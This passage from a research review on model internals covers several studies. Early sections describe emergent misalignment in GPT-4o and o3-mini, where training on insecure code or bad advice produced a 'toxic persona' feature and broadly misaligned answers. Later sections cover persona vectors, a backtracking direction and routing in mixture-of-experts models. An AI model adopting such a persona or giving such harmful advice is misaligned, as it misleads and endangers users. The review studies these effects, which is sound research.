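If 10% of the states with the behavior lie at a distance of 3 and the rest at the center, their average squared distance is 0.9. The average is also 0.9 if 90% of them lie at a distance of 1 and the rest at the center.

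Comparisons between public base models and their instruction-tuned versions also give mixed results. Across ten pairs, the separation between repetitive and normal states in activation space increased after instruction tuning in four and decreased in six. Steering had a stronger effect on repetition in seven of the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't simply weaken the mechanism behind repetition, but these models went through different mixtures of training, so the comparison can't show which method caused the changes.

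### Bad advice and the toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a dictionary fitted before supervised fine-tuning can be very useful for explaining GPT-4o's new behavior. This suggests that the fine-tuning did not mainly rewrite the model's directions. Each training set contained 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance.

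The OpenAI researchers ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their mean activation rose on 44 test prompts. They steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000 and narrowed these down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these was the feature for morally questionable characters described earlier, which they call the toxic persona feature. Its mean activation had the tenth-largest increase of any feature. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

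Steering with the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers used the strongest intervention that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Among the models they examined, the feature's increase also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

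Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, with no other change, improved its predictions of the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worsened them in almost all the good-advice datasets. This helps explain why supervised training on bad advice would strengthen a feature the model already had, since doing so would immediately reduce the training loss. The feature's effects extended well beyond the subject of the advice.

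The study's averages don't separate how often the feature activates from how strongly, though recruitment probably played a large part. The SAE allows 64 active features per token, so the average feature is active on only about 0.003% of tokens, and before fine-tuning this feature activated very little on ordinary instructions. A large rise from such a low level is hard to produce unless the feature activates on more tokens. But the ordinary instructions were not the 44 test prompts, and because this is a TopK SAE, the feature could also have entered the top 64 because competing features weakened.

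The feature and the behavior also changed at different proportions of bad training data. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A behavior can therefore appear suddenly after a feature has already been rising, so its sudden appearance is poor evidence that a component has just switched on.

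The reverse happened when they retrained a misaligned model on good examples. Around 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level, so part of the internal change remained.

The toxic persona feature doesn't account for every kind of misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on some human-written datasets made it slightly incoherent and occasionally misaligned without activating the feature much. The researchers think this is a different effect, perhaps caused by training the model on answers unlike its own. So even within supervised fine-tuning, the data can determine which features change.

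### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a character trait instead of searching a dictionary for features that changed. Like the refusal direction, a persona vector is the difference between two average activations, in this case with and without the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The method is automated and needs only a description of the trait. The paper focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but also tests politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

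Steering is again the causal test. Adding the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination produced answers with those traits, and subtracting a vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. *Persona vectors* also uses these directions to predict and control personality shifts during training. If a direction found before training predicts a later shift, that shift probably didn't require an entirely new direction.

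However, a persona vector can't by itself distinguish recruitment from reweighting. The usual measurement is the projection, or how far a state extends along the vector, and its average has the same ambiguity as a feature's mean activation. Nearly every token has some projection, and there is no threshold below which the trait counts as off.

A 2026 follow-up, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, complicates these measurements. It extracts trait vectors again while prompting the model to adopt different personas. The vector for a given trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between personas. These differences were consistent across traits and matched differences in how well the vectors worked for steering and detection.

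A prompt can't change the model's weights, so the model apparently already had several ways to represent one trait and used different ones in different contexts. This matters for studies of fine-tuning because training can also change the persona. If a trait's projection onto the original vector falls after fine-tuning, the trait may have weakened, or the model may have switched to another direction it already had. Extracting the vector again from the fine-tuned model would help distinguish these cases.

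### The backtracking direction

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, reject what they have written and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues studied this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). The model is a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that it learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, which is also a form of supervised training.

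They found a direction in the original Llama's activations and added it to both models. This caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the original. They also found that the characteristics of individual tokens could not trivially explain the effect, as they might if the direction merely made a word like "wait" more likely.

The difference must lie in how the later computation responds, as with the feature that Sun and colleagues added to two versions of Gemma-2-9B. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed an existing representation to form new circuits.

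Here too, steering doesn't show how often or how strongly either model activates the direction on its own. Ward and colleagues also suspect that several directions work together to produce backtracking, so one direction may capture only part of what training changed.

### Training on the model's own answers

The DPO experiments trained the model on pairs of answers prepared in advance, not on its own attempts. This may matter a great deal, because in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that receive a high reward.

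*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* includes reinforcement learning experiments on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance. In many of these settings, the models became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward contains much less information than a full example answer, so the paper suggests that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this, since models rewarded for bad advice mentioned personas other than ChatGPT more often, including a "bad boy persona". But the SAE measurements cover only the supervised models, so there is no direct evidence that reinforcement learning made the same features more active.

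The starting model also mattered more under reinforcement learning. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version, but safety training made no meaningful difference in the supervised experiments on GPT-4o. The researchers hypothesize that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers. A reward can strengthen a behavior only if the model sometimes produces it, whereas a supervised example can demonstrate something the model would almost never write.

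If this hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning should mostly build on features that are already active in some of the model's answers, while supervised training could more easily recruit features that are normally inactive. To test this, researchers would need to measure how often and how strongly the same features activate after each kind of training, in models whose behavior has changed by the same amount.

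## Does a mixture-of-experts model use different experts when it does something different?

A model can also change its behavior without further training. Within one answer, a reasoning model may plan an approach, carry out a calculation and then express doubt about the result, all with the same weights. An MoE model could use separate experts for each kind of work, or mostly the same experts in different proportions. For reasoning, the evidence favors mostly the same experts. For different languages, the model comes closer to using separate experts, but mainly in the early and late layers.

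### Six kinds of reasoning

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng collected 330 solutions to math problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. They split the reasoning into 78,955 short segments and had GPT-5.5 label each one as planning, execution (deriving something new), restatement, recalling a fact, reflection (checking or revising earlier work) or conclusion. They don't report how often people agree with these labels, and a sentence with both a doubt and a proposed check could count as either reflection or planning.

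They then trained linear probes, which predict the label from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare behaviors as much weight as common ones. Always guessing the most common behavior would score 0.096. A probe that read one layer's 128 router scores on a single token reached 0.608. The best probe on the model's full 2,048-number internal vector reached 0.658, and one that combined router scores from nine neighboring layers reached 0.659.

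Telltale words such as "wait" can explain only part of the probes' success. On whole-segment labeling, probes using router scores reached 0.709, compared with 0.624 for the tokens' initial vectors and 0.566 for word statistics. Leaving out the first five tokens of each segment, where such phrases often occur, lowered a similar probe's score only from 0.693 to 0.677.

Even so, a successful probe doesn't show that the behavior determines which experts run. Each router score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal vector, so information widely available in the vector tends to show up in the scores too. When Wang, Fayyaz and Peng compressed the full vectors from the same nine layers to the same total size as the router scores, the probe reached 0.657. The router scores are therefore convenient for reading the behavior, but they work no better than a general summary of the vector.

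### What the selected set hides

These probes read the scores of all 128 experts, including the 120 that don't run. If an expert's score rises from twentieth place to ninth during reflection, the expert stays inactive, but a probe can still use the rise. Scores can therefore show graded changes that don't appear in a list of active experts.

Over many tokens, however, some of the graded change reappears in how often the router selects each expert, as it did for features in the earlier threshold example. Suppose an expert runs on 6.25% of tokens, the average when the router selects 8 of 128 experts per token. If its score relative to the cutoff is normally distributed, raising that score by half a standard deviation makes it run on 15% of tokens.

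This may be why selections alone also reveal the behavior quite well over whole segments. A probe given only how often each expert in four layers ran during a segment scored 0.701 on new answers from the same dataset. Probes given average router scores reached 0.708 with one layer and 0.731 with nine. The comparison is loose because the probes used different layers and data, but it suggests that selection frequencies preserve most of the information about behavior. On a dataset from another domain, the selection probe's score fell to 0.561, so part of what it had learned was specific to the original material.

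### Different odds within a shared pool

The lists of the ten experts most associated with each behavior overlap by 0.51 on average between datasets. That is roughly seven shared experts, compared with about three for shuffled labels. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the ten experts were the same in all six datasets, which range from math and code to common sense.

The preferences are real and fairly general, but the model does not reserve these experts for one behavior. The ten experts on a list carry only 15–23% of the routing weight, compared with 8% if all 128 shared it equally. If the eight experts selected for a typical token have similar weights, one or two of them come from the list.

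The listed experts also process tokens from other behaviors. The expert in the earlier example runs on 6% of all tokens and 15% of reflection tokens. If reflection made up a fifth of the text, half of that expert's tokens would come from other behaviors.

A test on new datasets also suggests a shared pool. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng took the lists from one dataset and ranked the segments of another by how often they used the listed experts. The chance that a segment with the behavior ranked above one without it was 0.768 on average, 0.863 for reflection and only 0.631 for execution. Random ranking would give 0.5, and experts that ran only during their own behavior would give a value close to 1.

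In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three MoE models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many fields. They found that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. This group seems to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while more peripheral experts handle knowledge of particular fields.

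### What happens without the planning experts

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also used the behavior lists to shorten reasoning. They suppressed an expert by lowering its router score below that of every other expert in the layer, so that others took its place. They used separate development problems to choose which experts to suppress, then tested four MoE models on four benchmarks.

The models generated fewer tokens in all 16 combinations, with a median reduction of 30.4% and a maximum of 63.3%. Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 14 combinations and fell by at most 0.5 percentage points in the other two. Suppressing random sets of experts of the same size lengthened the answers in 14 of the 16, so the reduction depends on which experts are suppressed. Asking the model to be concise shortened the answers less than suppressing the selected experts did in every combination.

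All the sets that did best on the development problems suppressed planning experts, which is surprising because repeated checking would seem to come from too much reflection. On 100 competition math problems, suppressing 200 planning experts, about 3% of all the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, cut the model's output by 22%. Suppressing reflection experts made the output 5% longer. It contained fewer expressions of doubt but still included plans for new rounds of checking. Suppressing execution experts made the output 52% longer, and stronger suppression of them reduced accuracy to 40%.

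Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model, kept planning when Wang, Fayyaz and Peng suppressed its planning experts. They tested 314 points where the model had already given an answer and was about to start another stage of reasoning. From each point, they generated the continuation twice with the same random seed, with and without suppression, and used keywords to classify the first plan.

| Planning experts | Plans to finish | Plans to try a new angle | Reasoning ends within about 170 tokens |
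|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23 | 23 | 5% |
| Suppressed throughout | 68 | 11 | 17% |
| Suppressed only just before | 43 | 21 | 6% |

Most first plans fit neither category, so the counts cover only a minority of the 314 points. In those cases, suppression changed what the model planned to do next, but the effect depended on keeping the experts suppressed. After a brief suppression, the model planned to finish more often than usual, though it rarely stopped and tended to return to the check it had postponed.

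Suppressing the experts shortened the model's reasoning mostly after it had found an answer. Qwen3.6 typically reached its first answer 8% of the way through its reasoning, and suppression before that point had little effect, moving the answer from 441 tokens to 422. Suppression after that point had the same effect as suppressing the experts throughout, and accuracy on these problems rose from 84% to 97%.

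The results fit a shared pool of experts better than a separate set used only for planning. If planning had depended on a separate set, removing 200 of its experts should have damaged planning badly. Instead, the remaining experts can still produce a plan, but a different kind of plan becomes more likely. The results don't show whether the model's ordinary changes in routing cause its ordinary changes in behavior, because the researchers imposed the routing from outside.

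### Languages share the middle layers

Changing the language is a harder test of the shared pool, because a sentence and its translation may have hardly any tokens in common. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each layer's average router probabilities differed between English sentences and their translations in four MoE models. The differences were generally large in the first and last layers and much smaller in the middle. OLMoE, which was trained on very little non-English text, showed this pattern for only a few languages, such as French and Chinese.

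Middle-layer routing is also more similar to English for languages in which a model has better reading comprehension. In OLMoE, the correlation between reading comprehension and routing divergence from English was between −0.80 and −0.95 in these layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. The models had very poor reading comprehension in Bambara, and its routing stayed far from English at every depth.

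*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar pattern using each token's top-ranked expert instead of average probabilities. In 29 of 36 training configurations, routing was more similar across languages in the middle third of the layers than in the outer thirds. Training on more languages did not consistently make routing more language-specific.

When a model does the same task in different languages, it can give the same experts almost the same weight. *RA-MoE* (2026) found that in the middle layers of a DeepSeek-V2 model, a shared set of experts for school mathematics received 18.4% of the routing weight in English, 18.3% in Chinese and 17.5% in Spanish. But the comparison used only problems that the model had solved in all three languages, so the routing may differ more when the model fails.

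Even in the "shared" middle layers, not every language uses the same experts. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, compared the sets of experts that ran in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives each language's overlap with English.

| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
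| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

An overlap of 0.22 means that about 36% of the experts are the same, and 0.05 means about 10%. Bengali shares more experts with English in the middle layers than elsewhere, but still a minority. Average probabilities can make two languages look more similar than the selected sets do, because an expert with similar scores in both languages can fall just above the cutoff in one and just below it in the other.

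Zheng and colleagues also report that languages with a lot of training data and languages with little use almost entirely different experts, which they call routing isolation. The result covers only each language's 30 most-used experts, out of 6,144 across all layers. Even English and Chinese share hardly any of their top 30, so this comparison can't show that isolation is specific to languages with little data.

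### Removing the experts of one language

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested whether language-specific experts matter by blocking them in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They divided each expert's selection frequency in one language by the sum of its frequencies across all languages, and called the expert exclusive to that language if this share exceeded a threshold. An exclusive expert can still be selected in other languages. For example, if the router selected an expert on 30% of Bengali tokens and 2% of tokens in each of nine other languages, Bengali's share would be 62.5%.

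They blocked each language's exclusive experts at different depths and gave the model math problems in that language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Bengali and French, and a score for whether answers to the French problems were in French.

| Blocked experts | Bengali accuracy | French accuracy | French consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Early layers | 53.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
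| Middle layers | 84.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Late layers | 72.4 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

With the early experts for Bengali blocked, the model often misread problems in Bengali. With the late experts for French blocked, it still solved the problems but rarely wrote the answers in French. Blocking another language's experts generally had little effect. This is the clearest evidence here that an MoE model uses particular experts for a particular job.

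The evidence from the middle layers is less conclusive. Blocking exclusive experts there barely changed accuracy for most languages, although Swahili accuracy fell from 54.8% to 48.0%. But these layers contain fewer exclusive experts, so the intervention also blocked fewer.

Bandarkar and colleagues tried the opposite approach. They found 22 experts in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B that the model used much more often for English math than for general text. When the model worked on problems in other languages, they raised these experts' scores by half the standard deviation of all the scores in the layer. This made the router more likely to select these experts without forcing it to, and gave them more weight when it selected them.

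Average accuracy across ten languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0%, although Thai fell from 84.8% to 80.4%. The paper's opening figure shows Bengali rising from 77.6% to 82.4%, but its detailed results show a rise to 79.6%, which is five more correct answers out of 250. Steering slightly outside the middle layers reduced performance.

The boosted experts specialize in math, not in Bengali. Bandarkar and colleagues found no expert that specialized in both a task and non-English languages, using a strict cutoff that required activation at least 30 percentage points higher than on general text. The gain therefore suggests that the model does not always fully use its shared math experts when the problem is in another language. Chen and colleagues got a similar average gain, 1.9 points, by steering the middle layers toward experts associated with English.

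### More language training spreads the work

If languages had their own experts, more training in a language might be expected to concentrate its tokens on those experts. Two studies found the opposite through much of the network. The first, by Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, measured how evenly Hebrew tokens were spread across experts, using the entropy

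$$H = -\sum_i u_i \log_2 u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the share of a layer's assignments that go to expert $i$. Equal use of 128 experts gives 7 bits, and equal use of only 16 gives 4. In two pre-trained models, the entropy for Hebrew dropped sharply in the last layers, while English showed little of this concentration.

Further pre-training on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English spread the Hebrew tokens over more experts and increased the use of experts that served both languages. For Japanese, further pre-training corrected most of the concentration of tokens on a few experts, but supervised fine-tuning left it largely intact in the deepest layers. The two kinds of training also used different data, so the training method alone may not explain the contrast.

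Some of the added experts may have become active because training included a small penalty for uneven use of experts, and not only because the model learned the language. When Bar Joseph and colleagues removed the penalty in a test run, routing stayed closer to its original pattern.

In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) gave the mostly English OLMoE balanced training on 35 billion more tokens in seven languages. The non-English languages' use of experts became more spread out, approaching that of English. Routing differences between languages grew mainly in the final layers and not much in the middle layers, although the researchers had expected the training to make routing more language-specific.

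Those routing differences depended more on how many tokens two languages shared than on whether they belonged to the same family. Routing differed less between languages with more shared vocabulary (rank correlation −0.56), while the correlation with family similarity had a magnitude of only 0.11. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had similar routing. Routing differed between English and Dutch, which are related but share only about 9% of their tokens. Some experts that seem to specialize in a language may therefore specialize in certain tokens.

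### The same word with two meanings

Experiments with ambiguous words avoid this problem by keeping the token the same and changing only its meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences that contained the same word in either the same sense or different ones, such as carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water. They measured the overlap between selected experts with a correction for chance:

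$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Here $o$ is the number of experts in common, $k$ the number selected each time and $N$ the number available. In all six models tested, the overlap was higher when the sense was the same, particularly in the middle layers. Replacing a word with a synonym also preserved more experts than replacing it with a word of different meaning.

The effect is consistent but small. Averaged over layers, the differences in score were at most about 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 routed experts, that is less than half an expert per layer. A new meaning therefore makes some experts more or less likely to be selected but leaves most of the selection unchanged.

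Individual examples can show much larger differences. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts used for the word "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. But this is only one word, in an unusual model with 8,192 small experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives a more ordinary example from GPT-OSS-20B. In the first layer, the model used largely the same experts for the word "apple" whether the context was everyday life or programming. The overlap shrank in later layers, which is to be expected because the token's vector has taken in more of the surrounding text by then.

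### Counting newly used experts

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass. If the large model is an MoE, each additional expert it needs can slow the check. Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, therefore counted how many experts per layer each token added to those already used in the same draft of up to eight tokens.

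Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which selects eight experts per layer, used an average of 3.12 new experts per layer where the text switched between the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, compared with 2.66 at positions without a change of script. A change of script therefore added about half an expert per layer (0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.66).

The number of new experts did not show a similar rise where the draft first departed from the reference text. It averaged 3.30 just before the mismatch and 3.31 at the mismatch (interval for the difference: −0.05 to 0.07). A failed prediction by the small model therefore does not indicate that the large model has switched to different experts. In one example, the draft had "well" where the reference text had "clearly", and only 1.37 experts per layer were new.

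The script changes came from only a few responses, most of which contained code, so the rise may partly reflect a switch between code and prose. An expert also counted as new if it had not yet run in the current draft, even if it had run one sentence earlier. The model may therefore have been using the extra half an expert throughout the answer.

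## Does the change of experts cause the change in behavior?

*Routes of Reasoning* found that suppressing planning experts shortens a model's reasoning. Blocking late-layer experts for French stops a model from answering in French. These interventions show that experts can control a behavior, but when training or a prompt changes what a model does, the change of experts could still be a side effect rather than the cause, because anything that alters a token's vector also alters the router's input.

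Aleksandrov and colleagues tested this by copying an adapted model's routing into the original model. This reproduced almost none of the adapted model's improvement. But retraining only the original model's router reproduced most of it.

### Three ways to adapt a frozen model

The task was to give online comments any of five labels, such as "threat" or "insult", or none. Each answer scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a partly correct set of labels. A model that never gives a label scores about 0.33, because a third of the comments have no label.

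The researchers froze all the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B and adapted the models only through their context. In GEPA, a language model repeatedly critiques and rewrites the instruction. Prompt tuning adds learned vectors to the input, as if they were extra tokens. Prefix tuning adds learned vectors that attention can read at every layer.

The table gives the scores, with 500 learned vectors for prompt and prefix tuning. It also gives the share of routing that moved in the first and last quarters of the layers. This share is the total variation distance, measured on the comments themselves, which are the same in every version.

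| | Qwen3 score | Qwen3 routing moved | GPT-OSS score | GPT-OSS routing moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.461 | – | 0.631 | – |
| GEPA | 0.730 | 3–4%, then 3–4% | 0.755 | 3%, then 7% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.832 | 11–17%, then 5–8% | 0.800 | 9–11%, then 6% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.807 | 11–17%, then 5–8% | 0.818 | 10–15%, then 23–28% |

The learned vectors changed routing two to four times as much as GEPA did, averaged over all layers. They also raised the scores more, but this alone doesn't show that the rerouting caused the improvement.

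In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the same change in behavior occurred with and without a particular shift in experts. The original model reasons before it answers, but both tuned versions answer directly. With prefix tuning, the comment tokens in the late layers moved toward the experts that the original model uses for reasoning (the cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.45 to 0.61). With prompt tuning they did not (−0.16 to 0.16), although the model still stopped reasoning.

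### Drift without benefit

Internal changes can be large without improving performance. Aleksandrov and colleagues showed this with Gemma 2 2B, a dense model, on the same task. They padded its prompt to the length of an adapted prompt, but did not optimize the padding for the task. The padding moved the model's internal vectors, made classifiers trained on the original vectors less accurate, and lowered the score.

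The shift also had the same shape as a useful one. In early layers, most of it was the same for every comment, and in later layers the rest was spread over many directions. The size and shape of such a shift are therefore not evidence that it helps.

In the Gemma 2 2B control, prefix tuning raised the score from about 0.61 to about 0.81. Gemma has no router, so these adaptations can work without any rerouting, but the control doesn't show how much the padding would have changed routing.

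### How much routing changes when behavior hardly does

Reinforcement learning provides a baseline for how much routing changes when a model is updated. The model writes a batch of answers, and training usually updates it several times on that batch, so researchers can compare routing on the same text before and after an update. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) reports that after a single update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, roughly 10% of the experts selected for the same text were different.

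They argue that the probability of a whole response stays fairly stable through such changes because the model keeps its general command of language, but they don't measure this. The probabilities of individual tokens fluctuated so much that GRPO, a common training algorithm, failed to converge unless training reused the old expert selections, a technique called routing replay.

The selected experts sometimes change without any update to the model's weights. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) separates routing changes caused by weight updates from those caused by using different software to generate answers and to train on them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, isolated the software's effect by running the same Qwen3-30B-A3B weights on the same text in two programs. The programs do the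 same mathematics with slightly different rounding, but about 10% of the selections changed, counting one selection per token and layer, and 94% of tokens had a change in at least one layer. A rounding error can swap two experts that are nearly tied at the cutoff.

Comparing these figures requires knowing whether they count changed selections or replaced experts. A changed selection may replace only one of eight experts, so a change in 10% of selections could mean that only 1–2% of the selected experts are different. *PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller breakdown from the end of a GRPO run. Between the version of the model that wrote the answers and the version in training, 76.9% of selections were identical, 19.6% differed in one expert, and 3.5% differed in two or more. This means that 3.3% of the selected experts, or slightly more, were replaced.

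| Comparison, all on versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Selections changed | Experts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, two programs | about 10% | about 1–2% |
| Old and current version late in a GRPO run | 23% | at least 3.3% |
| Before and after one update | not reported | about 10% |
| Without and with 500 learned vectors | 87–90% | 21–22% |

The comparison is rough because the texts and training settings differ, and the two reinforcement learning figures differ by a factor of three. The counts also exclude the changes an update makes to the experts' own weights. Still, the learned vectors replaced only about twice as many experts as a single small update can. A finding that 10% of the experts had changed would, on its own, be poor evidence of a change in behavior.

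Some of these swaps do affect the output. When Ma and colleagues made the training program reuse the other program's expert selections, the difference between the two programs' token probabilities fell by half, nearly to the level of a dense model. The swaps had therefore caused much of the difference, though it was tiny even before the change.

Swapping two experts that compute the same thing has no immediate effect, but *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training then adjusts a different expert, so the swap can still influence what the model learns next. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that freezing the router to stop fluctuations in routing made the model less able to adapt.

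### Copying the adapted routes into the original model

Aleksandrov and colleagues used a form of routing replay to test whether the new routes produce the benefit of an adaptation. They recorded how the adapted Qwen model routed each token of the user's message, then imposed those routes on the original model. They copied the selected experts (recruitment) and the gate weights (reweighting), both separately and together.

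| Imposed on the original model | Change in score, prompt-tuned routes | Change in score, prefix-tuned routes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected experts only | −0.014 | +0.007 |
| Gate weights only | +0.005 | +0.031 |
| Both | −0.002 | +0.034 |
| Random experts, same number replaced | −0.012 | +0.014 |
| Improvement to be explained | 0.373 | 0.348 |

Copying both the expert selection and the gate weights closed none of the gap for prompt tuning and about a tenth of it for prefix tuning. Nearly all of that tenth came from the gate weights. The newly selected experts did no better than randomly chosen ones, so there is no sign that recruiting them helped.

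The original model's score is easy to raise, so even random experts could raise it. Removing the less-used half of the experts in every layer raised the score from 0.466 to 0.575, even though the share of completely correct answers fell from 21% to 17%. Small gains on this measure therefore don't necessarily mean that the model judges comments better.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers gave the adapted models the original model's routes. The scores fell by only 0.014 for prompt tuning and 0.023 for prefix tuning, compared with 0.015 and 0.010 for random replacements. An adapted model therefore keeps nearly all of its improvement when the user message goes through the experts that the original model would have used. This also answers the objection that the new experts in the first experiment might help only in combination with the vectors that the adaptation produces.

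The adapted models do depend on experts that suit the user's message, but the routing changes that came with the adaptation made little difference. Imposing the routes recorded for a different comment lowered the adapted models' scores by 0.24 and 0.39, although this also replaced more of the experts (38–39%, compared with 21–22%).

The researchers copied routes only for the user's message, and each model routed the tokens of its answer as usual. If the important rerouting happens while the model writes the answer, this experiment would miss it.

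### Retraining only the router

For the opposite test, Aleksandrov and colleagues gave Qwen its original context and trained only its 48 router matrices on 1,000 labeled comments. These matrices hold 12.6 million of the model's 30 billion parameters. The score rose from 0.461 to 0.800, a gain of about 90% of the improvement from prompt tuning. The retraining changed 8% of the routing on the comments, less than the learned vectors did.

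The two results are compatible. Retraining shows that some change in routing is enough to produce the behavior, but copying the particular change that accompanied the adaptation was not enough, at least on the user's message.

For example, suppose the model labels a comment an insult if a value in its internal vector exceeds 1, and that value is only 0.5 for one comment. A learned prefix might add 0.6 through attention. The altered vector might also cause the router to swap an expert near the selection cutoff, which adds another 0.02. Copying only the swap into the original model gives 0.52, so the model still doesn't label the comment an insult. But if researchers train the router on labeled comments, training may produce expert choices or gate weights that add the 0.6 without the prefix.

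Retraining the router raised the GEPA version's score from 0.730 to 0.803, but changed the scores of the versions with learned vectors by no more than 0.009. This is consistent with the learned vectors and the retrained router supplying the same missing correction. It would also happen if the versions with learned vectors were already close to the highest score any method can reach on this task.

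Similarly, in the dense Gemma model, a simple linear map trained to correct the final internal vectors, without any adapted context, recovered 89% of the gain from prompt tuning and 79% of the gain from prefix tuning. The map is a third way to get the behavior, but the paper avoids claiming that prompt and prefix tuning work like the map.

Retraining the router doesn't show that recruitment produced the gain, because it changes gate weights as well as selections. Yoon and colleagues show mathematically that the training signal acts directly only on experts the router has selected, so much of the effect could be reweighting. Copying the retrained router's selections and gate weights separately into the original model would help to settle this. It would also test the copying method, because if routes known to work had no effect when imposed only on the user's message, the earlier null result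 would be much weaker evidence.

### Better routes for difficult tokens

A smaller change to the router can also affect behavior. Yoon and colleagues call a token fragile if its average probability under their 32 alternative sets of experts is 0.5 or less. They found that the choice of experts matters most for these tokens, which made up 6.9% of the tokens in correct solutions to math problems.

In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's choice on fragile tokens was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time, against 3% expected by chance. But it was among the best ten 37% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. The router therefore seems to make middling choices on these tokens rather than especially bad ones. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the possible improvement, because it picks the best of 33 sets after the correct token is known, and some sets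 will do well by luck.

The pattern appears in several layers and models. In Qwen, the best set raised the probability of a fragile token by 11.4 percentage points in the first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. In the last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B, the best set raised it by 12 to 25 points.

Yoon and colleagues then trained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. They used about 2,200 correct solutions for each of two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Wherever a model predicted a token poorly, they sampled alternative sets of experts and used a variant of DPO to train the router to favor the best of these sets over the one it had selected.

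They tested the updated models on 90 competition math problems, with 160 attempts at each, and measured the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. Both updated models did slightly better than the originals for most numbers of attempts, but the difference was statistically clear only over part of the range.

The improvement in scores is hard to attribute to better predictions. On solutions written by the original model, the average probability of the correct next token is roughly 90% with either router. Yoon and colleagues reasonably present the update as a demonstration that changing the router can fix some errors. As with the comment labels, a model can have useful experts that its router doesn't select, but this leaves open how an ordinary change in behavior happens.

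### Rarely used experts that the model needs

A change in routing may be a poor guide to what caused a behavior, and the amount of routing an expert receives is also an unreliable guide to how much the model needs it, as the super experts mentioned earlier show.

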